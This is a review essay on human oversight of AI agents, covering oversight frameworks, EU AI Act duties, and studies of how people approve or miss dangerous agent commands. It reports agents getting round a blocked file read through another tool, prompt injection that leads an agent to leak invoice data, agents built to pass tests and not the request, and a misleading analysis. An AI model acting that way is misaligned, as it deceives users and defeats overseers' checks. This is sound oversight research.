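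Sheridan and Verplank's scale covers whether the computer reports back, but not whether the report should describe a goal, a plan or a single action.

Feng and colleagues propose that outside bodies certify the highest level at which an agent may operate. A buyer would learn from a level 4 certificate that a person signs off on important actions, but not whether that person sees enough to refuse the wrong ones. The proposal's scale also covers only the user, defined as whoever makes the initial request, so it leaves out an auditor who arrives a week later or a manager who set the rules.

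### The Dagstuhl framework

A framework that does make room for several overseers came out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports that the seminar brought together specialists in AI, psychology, philosophy, law and the design of human-computer systems. Gaube and colleagues published the framework in March 2026.

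The framework separates a task layer from an oversight layer. The task layer contains the AI system, the people who work with it and the organisation around them. The oversight layer contains the people who watch for risks, their tools and their own organisation. One person can belong to both layers. For example, a doctor may both use a diagnostic system and correct it. Overseers monitor the task, assess the risk, decide what to do and intervene, then monitor the effect.

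Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or halt individual outputs before they do harm. In systemic oversight, people look for patterns over many cases and may redesign or retrain the system. In compliance oversight, people enforce laws and contracts.

Their hiring example shows why each layer needs its own view. An AI system transcribes recorded job interviews and scores each applicant's suitability from 0 to 100 per cent. Poor sound makes the transcripts less accurate, especially for applicants whose first language isn't English, which can lower their scores.

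The hiring manager sees the sound quality and transcription errors for one applicant, and can ignore the score and assess that person independently. A technician sees how scores and errors vary between groups over time, and can switch the scoring off. A compliance officer judges whether the problems the others report amount to unfairness, and can also stop the scoring. The manager would have trouble using individual cases to spot a pattern across hundreds of applicants, and the technician's charts don't show whether a particular applicant can do the job.

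According to Gaube and colleagues, monitoring succeeds only if the relevant signs are available and the overseer notices them and interprets them correctly. A more detailed display makes more signs available, but it can also make the important ones harder to notice.

To intervene, an overseer needs permission, skill and willingness as well as understanding. The intervention must also be feasible, given its cost, its risks and the time it takes.

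Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two formally appointed overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. Teams of co-authors filled in the templates, so the exercise suggests that the framework helps specialists find gaps on paper, but it did not measure whether overseers then catch more errors. Gaube and colleagues acknowledge that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems made of many interacting agents, which may need guardrails before deployment. In those cases, people's main remaining power is to set limits in advance.

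### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight for high-risk AI systems, and divides the duty between the provider that develops a system and the deployer that uses it. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Oversight has to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to it must be able to:

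- understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor its operation
- remain aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

The European Commission's *Article 26* page says that deployers must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities.

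Sterz and colleagues compared an almost final version of the Act with their four conditions. They found that it covers power, knowledge and self-control but has little on intentions, since the law regulates what people do. They criticise the Act's list of requirements as uneven, because a stop button is concrete while understanding a system's limitations could mean many things. The list also mentions the system's output but not its input, although an overseer may need to understand both.

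Neither article specifies whether overseers should see goals, plans or individual actions. Providers could argue that either a well-made summary or a complete log meets the requirement. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

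An employee who uses an AI system at work can also be its legally assigned overseer, according to a talk by the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg that Langer and colleagues summarise. Private users have no such oversight duty. She left open how companies should apply the rules to more autonomous agents.

The oversight duties do not apply yet. The AI Omnibus, an amending regulation, came into force on 27 July 2026. The National Law Review reports that it postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Such systems include those used in employment, education, credit assessment and critical infrastructure. For high-risk AI inside regulated products such as medical devices, FEDIL, Luxembourg's business federation, gives the new date as 2 August 2028. An agent that screens job applicants would probably come under the December 2027 deadline. The storage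 agent probably falls outside the high-risk rules, unless the company uses it in one of the listed areas.

### Privacy and the choice of view

An overseer with the full trace can read whatever the agent read. That may include colleagues' salaries, patients' messages or passwords, some of which the overseer has no right to see. Gaube and colleagues note that privacy problems can arise when people oversee conversations between users and AI in healthcare. Langer and colleagues mention patients who use mental health chatbots. A reviewer could catch dangerous advice by reading these conversations, but the patients may have written things they would not want a stranger to read.

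Article 26 requires deployers to keep the system logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly those on personal data, provide otherwise.

Withholding detail can hide an error, because the missing text may contain the only sign of it. Sometimes a less detailed view is enough to reveal the error while protecting privacy. For example, a display comparing the amount of data copied with the amount about to be deleted would expose the storage agent's mistake without revealing what any file contains. When overseers need to see the content itself, an organisation can let them open it for a stated reason and record who opened what. Employees' requests to their agents deserve similar care, since a manager who could read all of them would learn far more about the staff than setting policy requires.

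The defaults below are judgements based on these considerations, and an organisation would have to adjust them to its risks. They also allow a person to hold two roles, with the access that each role gives.

| Overseer | Default view | Powers | Limits on access |
|---|---|---|---|
| User watching their own agent | The goal as the agent understood it, the plan, and any action that nobody could undo, with drill-down to the rest | All six, within the limits that the manager has set | No data that the user could not open without the agent; passwords hidden |
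| Operator of many agents | The current step of each agent, its alarms and its requests for a decision, with drill-down into a run that raises an alarm | Stop any agent; approve or veto actions where the display gives enough evidence; pass edits and takeovers to the user | Contents of files and messages hidden unless the alarm concerns them |
| Auditor | The complete trace of a finished run, with independent records of what changed | None over the finished run; recommend new limits for later ones | Only the runs under review; names and health details masked where the inquiry does not need them; a record of what the auditor opens |
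| Manager | Totals, incident reports and the permissions now in force | Set limits, decide which actions need approval, and suspend an agent throughout the organisation | No routine access to employees' individual traces; only relevant extracts after an incident |

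## Reviewing every action

An overseer who must approve each of the storage agent's commands has a chance to stop it from deleting `projects`. Reviewing every action would be close to a complete safeguard if agents did harm only through their actions, a person saw each action before it happened, and that person recognised and refused the harmful ones. Each of these assumptions has exceptions, and the weakest is that people recognise harmful actions.

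### Harm that a single command does not show

Agents affect files, accounts and other people's systems through their tool calls, but an approval prompt usually shows the text of a command, not the effects that could cause harm. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In one, an agent tried to delete a file named `~`. The command line reads that character as the user's home directory, so the agent deleted that directory instead.

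The command a reviewer is asked to approve can also look ordinary. Zhong and colleagues describe an agent that builds a program with a standard command, one that developers run many times a day. If a package the program depends on is malicious, the build may read the user's private login key and change their terminal settings, but the reviewer sees only the usual command.

Sometimes the harm depends on what the agent did earlier, as with the storage agent's deleted version history and compressed photographs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`, and the agent then asks to send that file. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is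 unremarkable, so someone who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

### Actions that nobody reviews

Few people who use approval prompts see every action. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent stops before most, but not all, actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Users then reduce the prompts further. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of active users of the terminal version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 62% had either switched permission checks off at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for terminal commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off.

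In 105 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, the way users reviewed requests contributed to the problem. Automatic approval was a factor in 80 reports and uninformative prompts in 31; some reports involved both. These counts show that when review fails, it is often because users have switched it off. They don't show how often review fails, because people post about disasters more than about successes.

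Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Even among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved without close review more often than those who didn't, possibly because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts. Whatever the reason, telling people about the danger may not be enough to make them review actions closely.

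A long run of approvals does not show that someone is happy for the agent to carry on, either. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference. A product that turns repeated approvals into a standing permission could therefore make a tired person's habit permanent.

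### Anthropic's test of human approval

The largest direct test of whether people recognise a dangerous command comes from Anthropic's August 2026 post on Claude Code's automatic check. A research vendor paid 1,053 testers to take part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered.

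Anthropic reports that 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. Its automatic classifier, a language model that labels each action safe or unsafe, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved and allowed 6 that testers blocked.

These counts imply that 110 commands got past both the classifier and the testers. If the testers had reviewed everything the classifier let through, the combined catch rate would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%. In this test, they caught about one in twenty of the 116 commands the classifier missed, which is worse than their overall rate.

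Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's block rate did not change with session length.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, up from the 93% reported in its *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026). Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the gap as a sign that people examine plans but approve commands with little scrutiny.

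The approval rate alone is weak evidence of that. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of all commands. The plan figure is also hard to interpret, because users can reject a sound plan because they changed their mind or would have done the job differently. Nobody checked how many of the rejected plans contained errors. The 39% suggests that people engage with plans and have opinions about them, but it doesn't measure how often they catch errors.

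The experiment is better evidence, but it has several limits. Anthropic published the result to promote its own check. The post doesn't list the commands, so outsiders can't judge how obvious the danger was. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it disappeared. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. A subtle mistake, such as choosing `projects` over `projects-old`, would also presumably be harder to spot than a command picked for being clearly dangerous.

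The comparison with the classifier also leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer who refused everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic reported in March that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by the company's staff. The August post gives no such figure for the testers.

Even allowing for these objections, 13.6% is a poor result. It suggests that people who approve commands in unfamiliar work, with little at stake, miss most of the dangerous ones. It is still unclear how much better an engineer does on a system they know and would have to repair.

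### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automatic check in real use during May and June 2026. Harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of sessions under the automatic check. These figures count only actions at the more serious end of Anthropic's scale, which starts at damage such as deleting rows from a live database.

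These percentages come only from sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had already flagged, in accounts that had agreed to let the company use their data. A model then graded how severe the harm was and how explicitly the user had requested it.

Differences in flagging alone could produce a gap this large. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, 10 of which ended in serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 160 manual sessions and 400 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, then 6.3% of the flagged manual sessions and 2.5% of the flagged automatic sessions would have ended in serious harm, even though the two modes were equally safe. There is no evidence that the flagging was this uneven, but the published percentages don't rule it out.

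Users also chose their own mode, since the automatic check was still optional in those months. Someone about to change a live database may have had good reason to keep manual approval on, which would put the riskier work in the manual group. And because so many users had set rules that skip the prompts, the comparison measures manual approval as people really use it. That is a sensible baseline for judging a proposed replacement, but it is weaker evidence of what careful review of every action could achieve.

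Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, commented on the results the day after Anthropic published them. He accepted that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. But he noted that the classifier still let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads. He gave the example of a package whose instructions tell the agent to download files before running its tests, using a download tool that steals data. He couldn't see how any version of the check would catch that.

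### Independent experiments

Nobody appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but people did considerably better in two smaller studies that asked them to approve or refuse an agent's actions one at a time.

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the task required, such as reading private messages or buying access to an airport lounge. The 34 participants who decided on every action blocked about 60% of these seven, but the rate varied widely by action. For example, 79% refused to let the agent announce publicly that they were travelling, while only 12% refused an unrequested call to the airport.

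Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and varied what the prompt showed. People who saw a short description of the action approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Adding the exact details of the action lowered this to 43%, and adding the user's original instructions and a full log of events lowered it to 32.5%. The approval rate was lowest, at 24.2%, with a display that connected the relevant events and stated their combined consequence, although the difference from the log was small enough to be due to chance.

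| Study and prompt | Share of requests that were harmful | Harmful requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | One planted command per session | 13.6% |
| Yan, plain-language description | 7 of 18 | 59.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, full log with instructions | 6 of 12 | 67.5% |

The studies differ in too many ways for a strict comparison. Yan's and Hossain's participants were there to supervise an agent, whereas Anthropic's testers saw themselves as doing a coding job. Still, it probably matters that harmful requests were common in the smaller studies and that most of the prompts explained more than those in commercial products. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a 2026 paper, reports that most commercial prompts show a raw command on a single line.

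Better information takes longer to read. The median decision in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 seconds with the short description and 39 seconds with the full log, and participants found the log considerably more demanding. At those speeds, 100 prompts would take 27 minutes with the description and 64 with the log. People with the log also refused more safe requests, 12.5% compared with 8.3%.

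### Reviewers who approve more over time

The experiments lasted minutes or hours. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used public GitHub records to follow 400 reviewers for up to seven months in 2025. The study covered pull requests, which are sets of proposed changes to a program that someone reviews before the project adopts them. AI agents had written all the changes, and each person had reviewed at least ten pull requests, for 11,429 reviews in total.

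Reviewers approved 30.1% of the time in the first half of their reviews and 36.8% in the second half. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%. Comments fell most among the reviewers who became more approving.

The agents may have improved, in which case approving more would be reasonable. Yu and colleagues did not measure the code's quality, so they can't rule this out. They did find that the typical pull request did not get smaller, and that approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. They think habituation under a growing workload fits best, because a reviewer with good reason to trust the agents might approve more but would still inspect as closely. That argument isn't conclusive, because better code gives a reviewer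 less to comment on, and people who trust a source for good reasons often check it less.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers and a new colleague, confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in the quality of the comments. Reviewers wrote fewer comments, but these were no vaguer, no more repetitive and no less likely to ask for a change than before.

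These reviewers judged finished work and could spend hours on it. Even at the end they approved well under half the time, although many of their other reviews were comments, not refusals. In these records, approval became gradually more common over months, a much milder change than the collapse within a single session that Anthropic reports. It is unknown whether this change let more bad code through.

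### Why people miss rare errors

Psychologists have studied this kind of task since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth investigated why radar operators missed signals late in a watch. His volunteers watched a clock-like pointer for two hours and reported when it occasionally made a double jump. Their performance dropped noticeably after the first half hour. Researchers call this loss of attention during long monitoring the vigilance decrement. The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test resembles it, though the testers were also working on a task between prompts.

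People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked people to look for tools in cluttered images, a task modelled on airport baggage screening. People missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. When tools were rare, people were quicker to decide that there was nothing to find.

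When dangerous requests are rare, reviewers also have a reason to approve more. Hossain and colleagues' participants with the full log blocked 67.5% of the unsafe requests and refused 12.5% of the safe ones. At those rates, someone reviewing 1,000 requests, one of them dangerous, would probably catch the dangerous one but would also refuse about 125 harmless ones, so fewer than one refusal in a hundred would be right. Each needless refusal delays the work, so a developer in this position soon learns that refusing is nearly always a mistake and starts to refuse less. That reduces delays but makes the developer more likely to approve the dangerous request.

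Too many requests at once can also overwhelm a reviewer. In July 1994 an explosion hit the Texaco oil refinery at Milford Haven in Wales, some hours after a lightning storm had upset the plant. The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that in the last 11 minutes before the explosion two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. People in Hossain and colleagues' study took 16 seconds over even the shortest prompts, and at that pace two operators would have got through only about 80 alarms. The operators had more alarms than anyone could have judged, however alert and careful, and the important ones looked much like the rest. A person who answers prompts from a dozen agents could end up in a similar position.

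Anthropic's two rates allow a rough estimate of what approval prompts achieve over a long session. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, exactly one of them is dangerous, and it is equally likely to come anywhere. Assume that the overseer blocks 17% of dangerous commands during the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards. The chance of stopping the dangerous one is

0.5 × 17% + 0.5 × 5% = 11%.

For a session of *n* prompts, where *n* is at least 50, the same assumptions give a chance of 5% + 600%/*n*. This is 8% for 200 prompts and approaches 5% as sessions get longer. The real decline is presumably gradual, which would make 11% slightly too high, and people who reach 50 prompts may differ from those who don't.

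By the same numbers, approval fatigue explains only a small part of the problem. If a fresh overseer took over after 50 prompts, the chance of stopping the command would rise from 11% to 17%. That is an improvement, but five in six dangerous commands would still go through. Yu and colleagues recommend shorter sessions and rotating reviewers for code review. These measures reduce tiredness, but they don't help someone who can't tell from one line of text that a command is dangerous, or who came to the session already used to clicking yes.

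### What a refusal stops

A person who recognises a harmful action can normally prevent it by refusing, but the agent may still cause the harm by trying another way to get the same result. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents that used a terminal command to display a file after a rule had blocked them from opening it with the built-in reading tool. A person's refusal has the same limitation if the product applies it to only one command. For example, an overseer who refuses to let an agent delete `projects` may later be asked to approve moving it to a temporary folder that the system empties every night. Salerno and colleagues therefore recommend that products let users distinguish between rejecting one action and ruling out a whole approach.

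### When action-level review is worth its cost

Anthropic's experiment is evidence against relying on people to review every action, but not against checking every action, which is broadly what the automatic classifier does with anything potentially harmful. Unlike people, software doesn't tire after dozens of commands. According to Anthropic, the classifier also ignores the agent's own explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

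Whether a person should also review an action depends on what the review adds to other safeguards. Let *q* be the probability that the action is harmful, *b* the probability that the reviewer would stop a harmful action that nothing else would stop, *H* the loss a harmful action would cause, and *c* the cost of the review. Ignoring cases where the reviewer blocks a harmless action, the review is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents, *qbH*, is greater than *c*.

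Suppose a review takes 30 seconds of an engineer's time, which costs about 50p, and a harmful action would cost £50,000. With no other safeguard and the testers' average blocking rate of 13.6%, review is worth its cost if more than about one action in 13,600 is harmful. Even poor review can therefore be worthwhile when the potential loss is large. But with the classifier in place, people in Anthropic's experiment stopped only 6 additional commands out of 1,053, which raises the threshold to about one harmful action in 570. Few routine commands are that dangerous, but a deletion in a live database might be.

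People can also raise *b* by giving more attention to fewer actions. Review works best when the reviewer knows the system, has the evidence on screen and has time to check it, and when the harm would be visible in the action itself. An engineer who approves one payment or one change to a live system a day can give it much more attention than one who approves 200 commands in a morning can give to each. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

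A user may be better placed than software to judge whether they have agreed to a risky action. In March, Anthropic tested its classifier on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than its user wanted, and the classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as risky but misclassified it as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to clean up a pull request has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. The user knows what they meant and can answer a direct question in a few seconds.

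Actions that people can undo rarely need approval beforehand. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds an agent's changes aside until the user accepts them. They tested it on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8, and in the other 3 the user could still reject the changes. With this system, users can review the resulting changes once instead of repeatedly guessing what a command will do. It can't recall an e-mail that has already gone out or undo the exposure of a password that someone else has read, so those actions still need a check before they happen.

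For the storage agent, this would mean letting it search, copy and compare folders without asking, but having it stop once, before it deletes anything, to show the engineer a list of the folders and their checked copies. The engineer would then have one decision to make, and the list would show that `projects` was the only folder without a copy.

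## Supervising through goals and plans

The company could ask the engineer only to set the goal and the limits, review the plan and judge the result, instead of having them check a list of folders before the deletions. This strategic oversight takes far less time than approving commands. But someone who doesn't follow the details may not know enough to notice a failure or deal with it.

### The case for staying out of the details

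People usually know what they want done better than they know which commands will do it. The engineer may not remember every option of a delete command, but can tell immediately that a plan to archive last month's invoices is wrong. Claude Code users also seem to engage more with plans, since they reject plans far more often than commands.

Many experienced users of coding agents would rather not follow every step. For *Hedwig* (2026), a system that adjusts how much a coding agent may do alone, researchers surveyed 21 experienced users. Eleven preferred to check in at key milestones, and two others preferred to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

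The time saved lets one person supervise more agents. At the speed people handled the shortest prompts in Hossain and colleagues' experiment, handling 100 requests an hour from one agent would take 27 minutes, so one person could supervise two agents. Someone who instead spent five minutes an hour on each agent's plan and results could supervise twelve.

Most mistakes also leave time for correction. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), Anthropic had Claude classify nearly a million tool calls from customers' agents. Claude judged only 0.8% of them to be irreversible actions, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Anthropic could not follow how calls combined over a whole run, so the study may have missed harms like the loss of the photographs, which took two commands.

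Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer, and that what matters is whether people are in a position to intervene. The company has a commercial interest in fewer approval prompts, though the experiments on approval give some support to the first claim. It is unclear whether people can still intervene well after weeks of not following the details.

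### How people fall out of the loop

People who hand work over to a machine often do badly when they have to take it back. Researchers call this the out-of-the-loop problem, and it develops gradually. An engineer who archives folders by hand has to find out who uses each one before deciding what to do with it. Once an agent makes the decisions, the engineer no longer needs to find out, and no longer comes across small surprises, such as a folder that turns out to be in use.

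After a few weeks, the engineer may not know which folders the agent has moved, why it left some alone or what it will delete next. When a colleague reports a missing file, the engineer has to find this out before starting a repair, and the agent may still be deleting things in the meantime. This delays the repair and makes it more likely to be wrong. For example, the engineer might restore a folder that the agent will delete again that night.

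In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies specialists' knowledge to a problem, which they then made fail. People with low situation awareness made decisions more slowly after the failure. How much awareness people lost depended largely on how much control they had kept.

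Endsley and Kiris considered several causes, including lapses of vigilance, poorer feedback and a shift from actively working things out to passively receiving information. Their results pointed to the last of these. Designers can restore missing feedback by adding it to a screen, but they will find it harder to make an overseer think a problem through.

The same pattern appears in many experiments, though not all. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), call it the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Their 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. A machine counted as more automated if it did more of the work at one stage or took on a later stage. The stages were, in order, gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it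 out.

For each experiment, the researchers ranked the conditions by degree of automation and by score, then calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of +1 means that scores rose with every increase in automation, and −1 means that they fell with every increase.

| What the experiments measured | Number of experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
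| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down and people took over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |

In Endsley and Kiris's experiment, the correlation was −0.84 both for performance after the failure and for situation awareness. But results varied across the eleven experiments that measured situation awareness. More automation reduced it in five, made no difference in four and improved it in two. The correlations measure how consistently results rose or fell, not by how much. The participants were students in 14 of the 18 experiments.

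The trade-off was sharpest when a machine went from analysing information to choosing what to do. Among the six experiments that included this change, the correlation with performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although only two of the six appear to have measured it. AI agents choose most of their own actions, so if the finding applies to them, an overseer should keep making some of the choices. Approving a plan may not be enough, because the agent has already made the choices and the overseer only has to agree.

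Researchers had hoped that intermediate levels of automation would keep people sufficiently involved, an idea that *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) explored. The meta-analysis found no level of automation below which adding more brought the benefits without this drawback.

The main challenge to these findings comes from a more realistic setting, a full-scope simulator of a nuclear plant. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested expert operators who ran test procedures with the help of software at several degrees of automation, and reported no support for the lumberjack effect. Wickens and colleagues object that one of the plant's valves failed, not the software, and that working software might well help people handle a broken valve. They add that eight crews in each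 condition may have been too few to show a difference, and that the operators' own ratings did fit the lumberjack pattern.

Wickens and colleagues were defending their own result, and they accept that whether the effect holds in real workplaces is still an open question. But their objection about the valve matters for AI agents, because an agent's overseer mainly has to handle the agent's own errors, a kind of error the nuclear study did not test.

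Agents may also be harder to take over from than the machines in the experiments. Those machines broke down completely, so people knew they had to act. The storage agent keeps running normally after it deletes the wrong folder, so the overseer has to notice the mistake before taking over. Correcting an agent partway through a job can be difficult too. One developer in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gave an agent the right information, but it did not get back on track, so the developer had to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again.

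### Loss of skill

An overseer who has lost track of a job can catch up by reading the trace, but that won't help someone who has forgotten how to do the job. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation takes away the routine work through which operators keep up their skills, then leaves them to handle the failures, which may require more skill than the routine work did. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the less prepared the operator is to intervene when it matters most.

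A very reliable agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people become complacent and its failures are harder to notice (Passi and Singh, 2026, *The Oversight Fallacy*).

Developers already describe something like this. One participant in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* wanted to change a font size in a program an agent had written, and first spent a long time understanding the code. Another released a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code looked right, but admitted they weren't qualified to judge Go code. In the *Hedwig* survey, 12 of the 21 users worried about losing their understanding of their own code.

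These are experiences and worries, not measurements of declining skill. Mitchell and colleagues cite research linking long use of AI to weaker critical thinking and lost skills, but much of it concerns AI in general, and they call some of it initial evidence. Developers do have the opportunity to get out of practice. In a later study of about 400,000 sessions, Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week, which for many people must replace a good deal of writing code by hand.

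Some lost skills don't matter. Few programmers can write machine code, and they rarely need to, because the software that produces it almost never makes mistakes they would have to fix. But agents make mistakes that people still have to find and repair. Losing skills would also make people worse at instructing agents, not just at handling emergencies. An engineer who has never archived a folder by hand may not know that the access log doesn't record access by programs, and so may not think to tell the agent to check whether the payroll program uses a folder.

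### What experienced users' interruptions show

Anthropic's February study provides the best evidence that people can stay involved without approving everything. By their 750th session, users used full automatic approval about twice as often as when they started, but they also interrupted the agent nearly twice as often, in about 9% of turns. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

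If Anthropic is right that experienced users still watch and step in when needed, these users have avoided the worst of the out-of-the-loop problem. But there are several other explanations.

Interruptions may replace refusals. A beginner who sees a wrong command in a prompt can refuse it, but someone who has switched the prompts off has to interrupt. Experienced users might therefore correct the agent no more often than beginners do. They may also have more to correct, either because an unchecked agent goes further wrong or because they give it harder work. Anthropic acknowledges that harder tasks could explain the rise in interruptions, and that new users started with manual approval because it was the default.

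Self-selection is another possibility. The figures cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. People who use an agent that heavily may have worked differently from the start.

The reasons for interrupting give limited support to Anthropic's view. In 32% of a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In others, users already had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves or had changed their minds about what they wanted. Claude classified the interruptions. The published figures don't separate beginners from experienced users, so they don't show whether the additional interruptions were corrections.

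The figures also provide little evidence about long runs, where the out-of-the-loop problem should be worst. The median turn lasts around 45 seconds, short enough for a user to keep watching. Even at the peak in January 2026, only about one turn in a thousand lasted longer than 45 minutes.

Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic's staff intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that intervening less improved oversight, because a more capable agent would both succeed more often and need less help.

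The rise in interruptions is good evidence that many experienced users are still watching. To find out whether they intervene at better moments, researchers would have to follow the same people over time, give them similar tasks containing known errors, and record which errors they stopped and how quickly.

### When the plan stands in for the work

In plan-level review, an overseer can approve a good plan that the agent then doesn't follow. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025 for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*. Many put considerable effort into planning with the agent so they would have less to fix later. They divided tasks into small pieces, questioned the agent's design and sometimes wrote the most important piece of code themselves. One had learned not to leave an agent alone on a large project, because it would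 make an important technical decision, forget it and make a different one hours later.

They rarely watched the agent work. When they reviewed the results, several assumed the agent had followed the plan, so they checked the plan instead of reading most of the code. One reported looking at the plan and not caring what the agent did in between. Several also took passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct.

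Mitchell and colleagues see these habits as a sign that people are getting worse at oversight. Dhanorkar and colleagues describe them more sympathetically, as necessary adaptations to work that nobody could review in full. Both may be right, since a shortcut can be unavoidable and still let errors through. The interviews don't show how often an agent departed from its plan, or how often a developer missed it. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers, and most of the tasks were small, which limits how far an agent can stray. Relying on the plan would be riskier in a run lasting hours.

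Tests can also be a poor proxy for what was requested. In *Building to the Test* (2026), agents had to rebuild a data table as a library of components that other programmers could reuse. The 222 tests examined the library only through a demonstration program, so an agent could pass them even if the library itself was poor. The researchers therefore audited the library separately, and they concluded that coding agents deliver what is checked rather than what was requested.

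Passi and Singh call the difference between what a user asks for and what an agent does the goal-plan-execution gap. An agent can misunderstand the goal when making a plan, and can depart from the plan when carrying it out. They did fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex perform ordinary research tasks.

In one task, the agent had to work out whether fruit flies moved differently when a small light was on. The correct method was to calculate each fly's average speed with the light on and with it off, then average across the flies. The agent produced a tidy file whose numbers fell within the accepted range, and the scientists at first believed it had succeeded. When they reviewed its steps, they found that it had used data from only one fly, whose speeds happened to be close to the group average.

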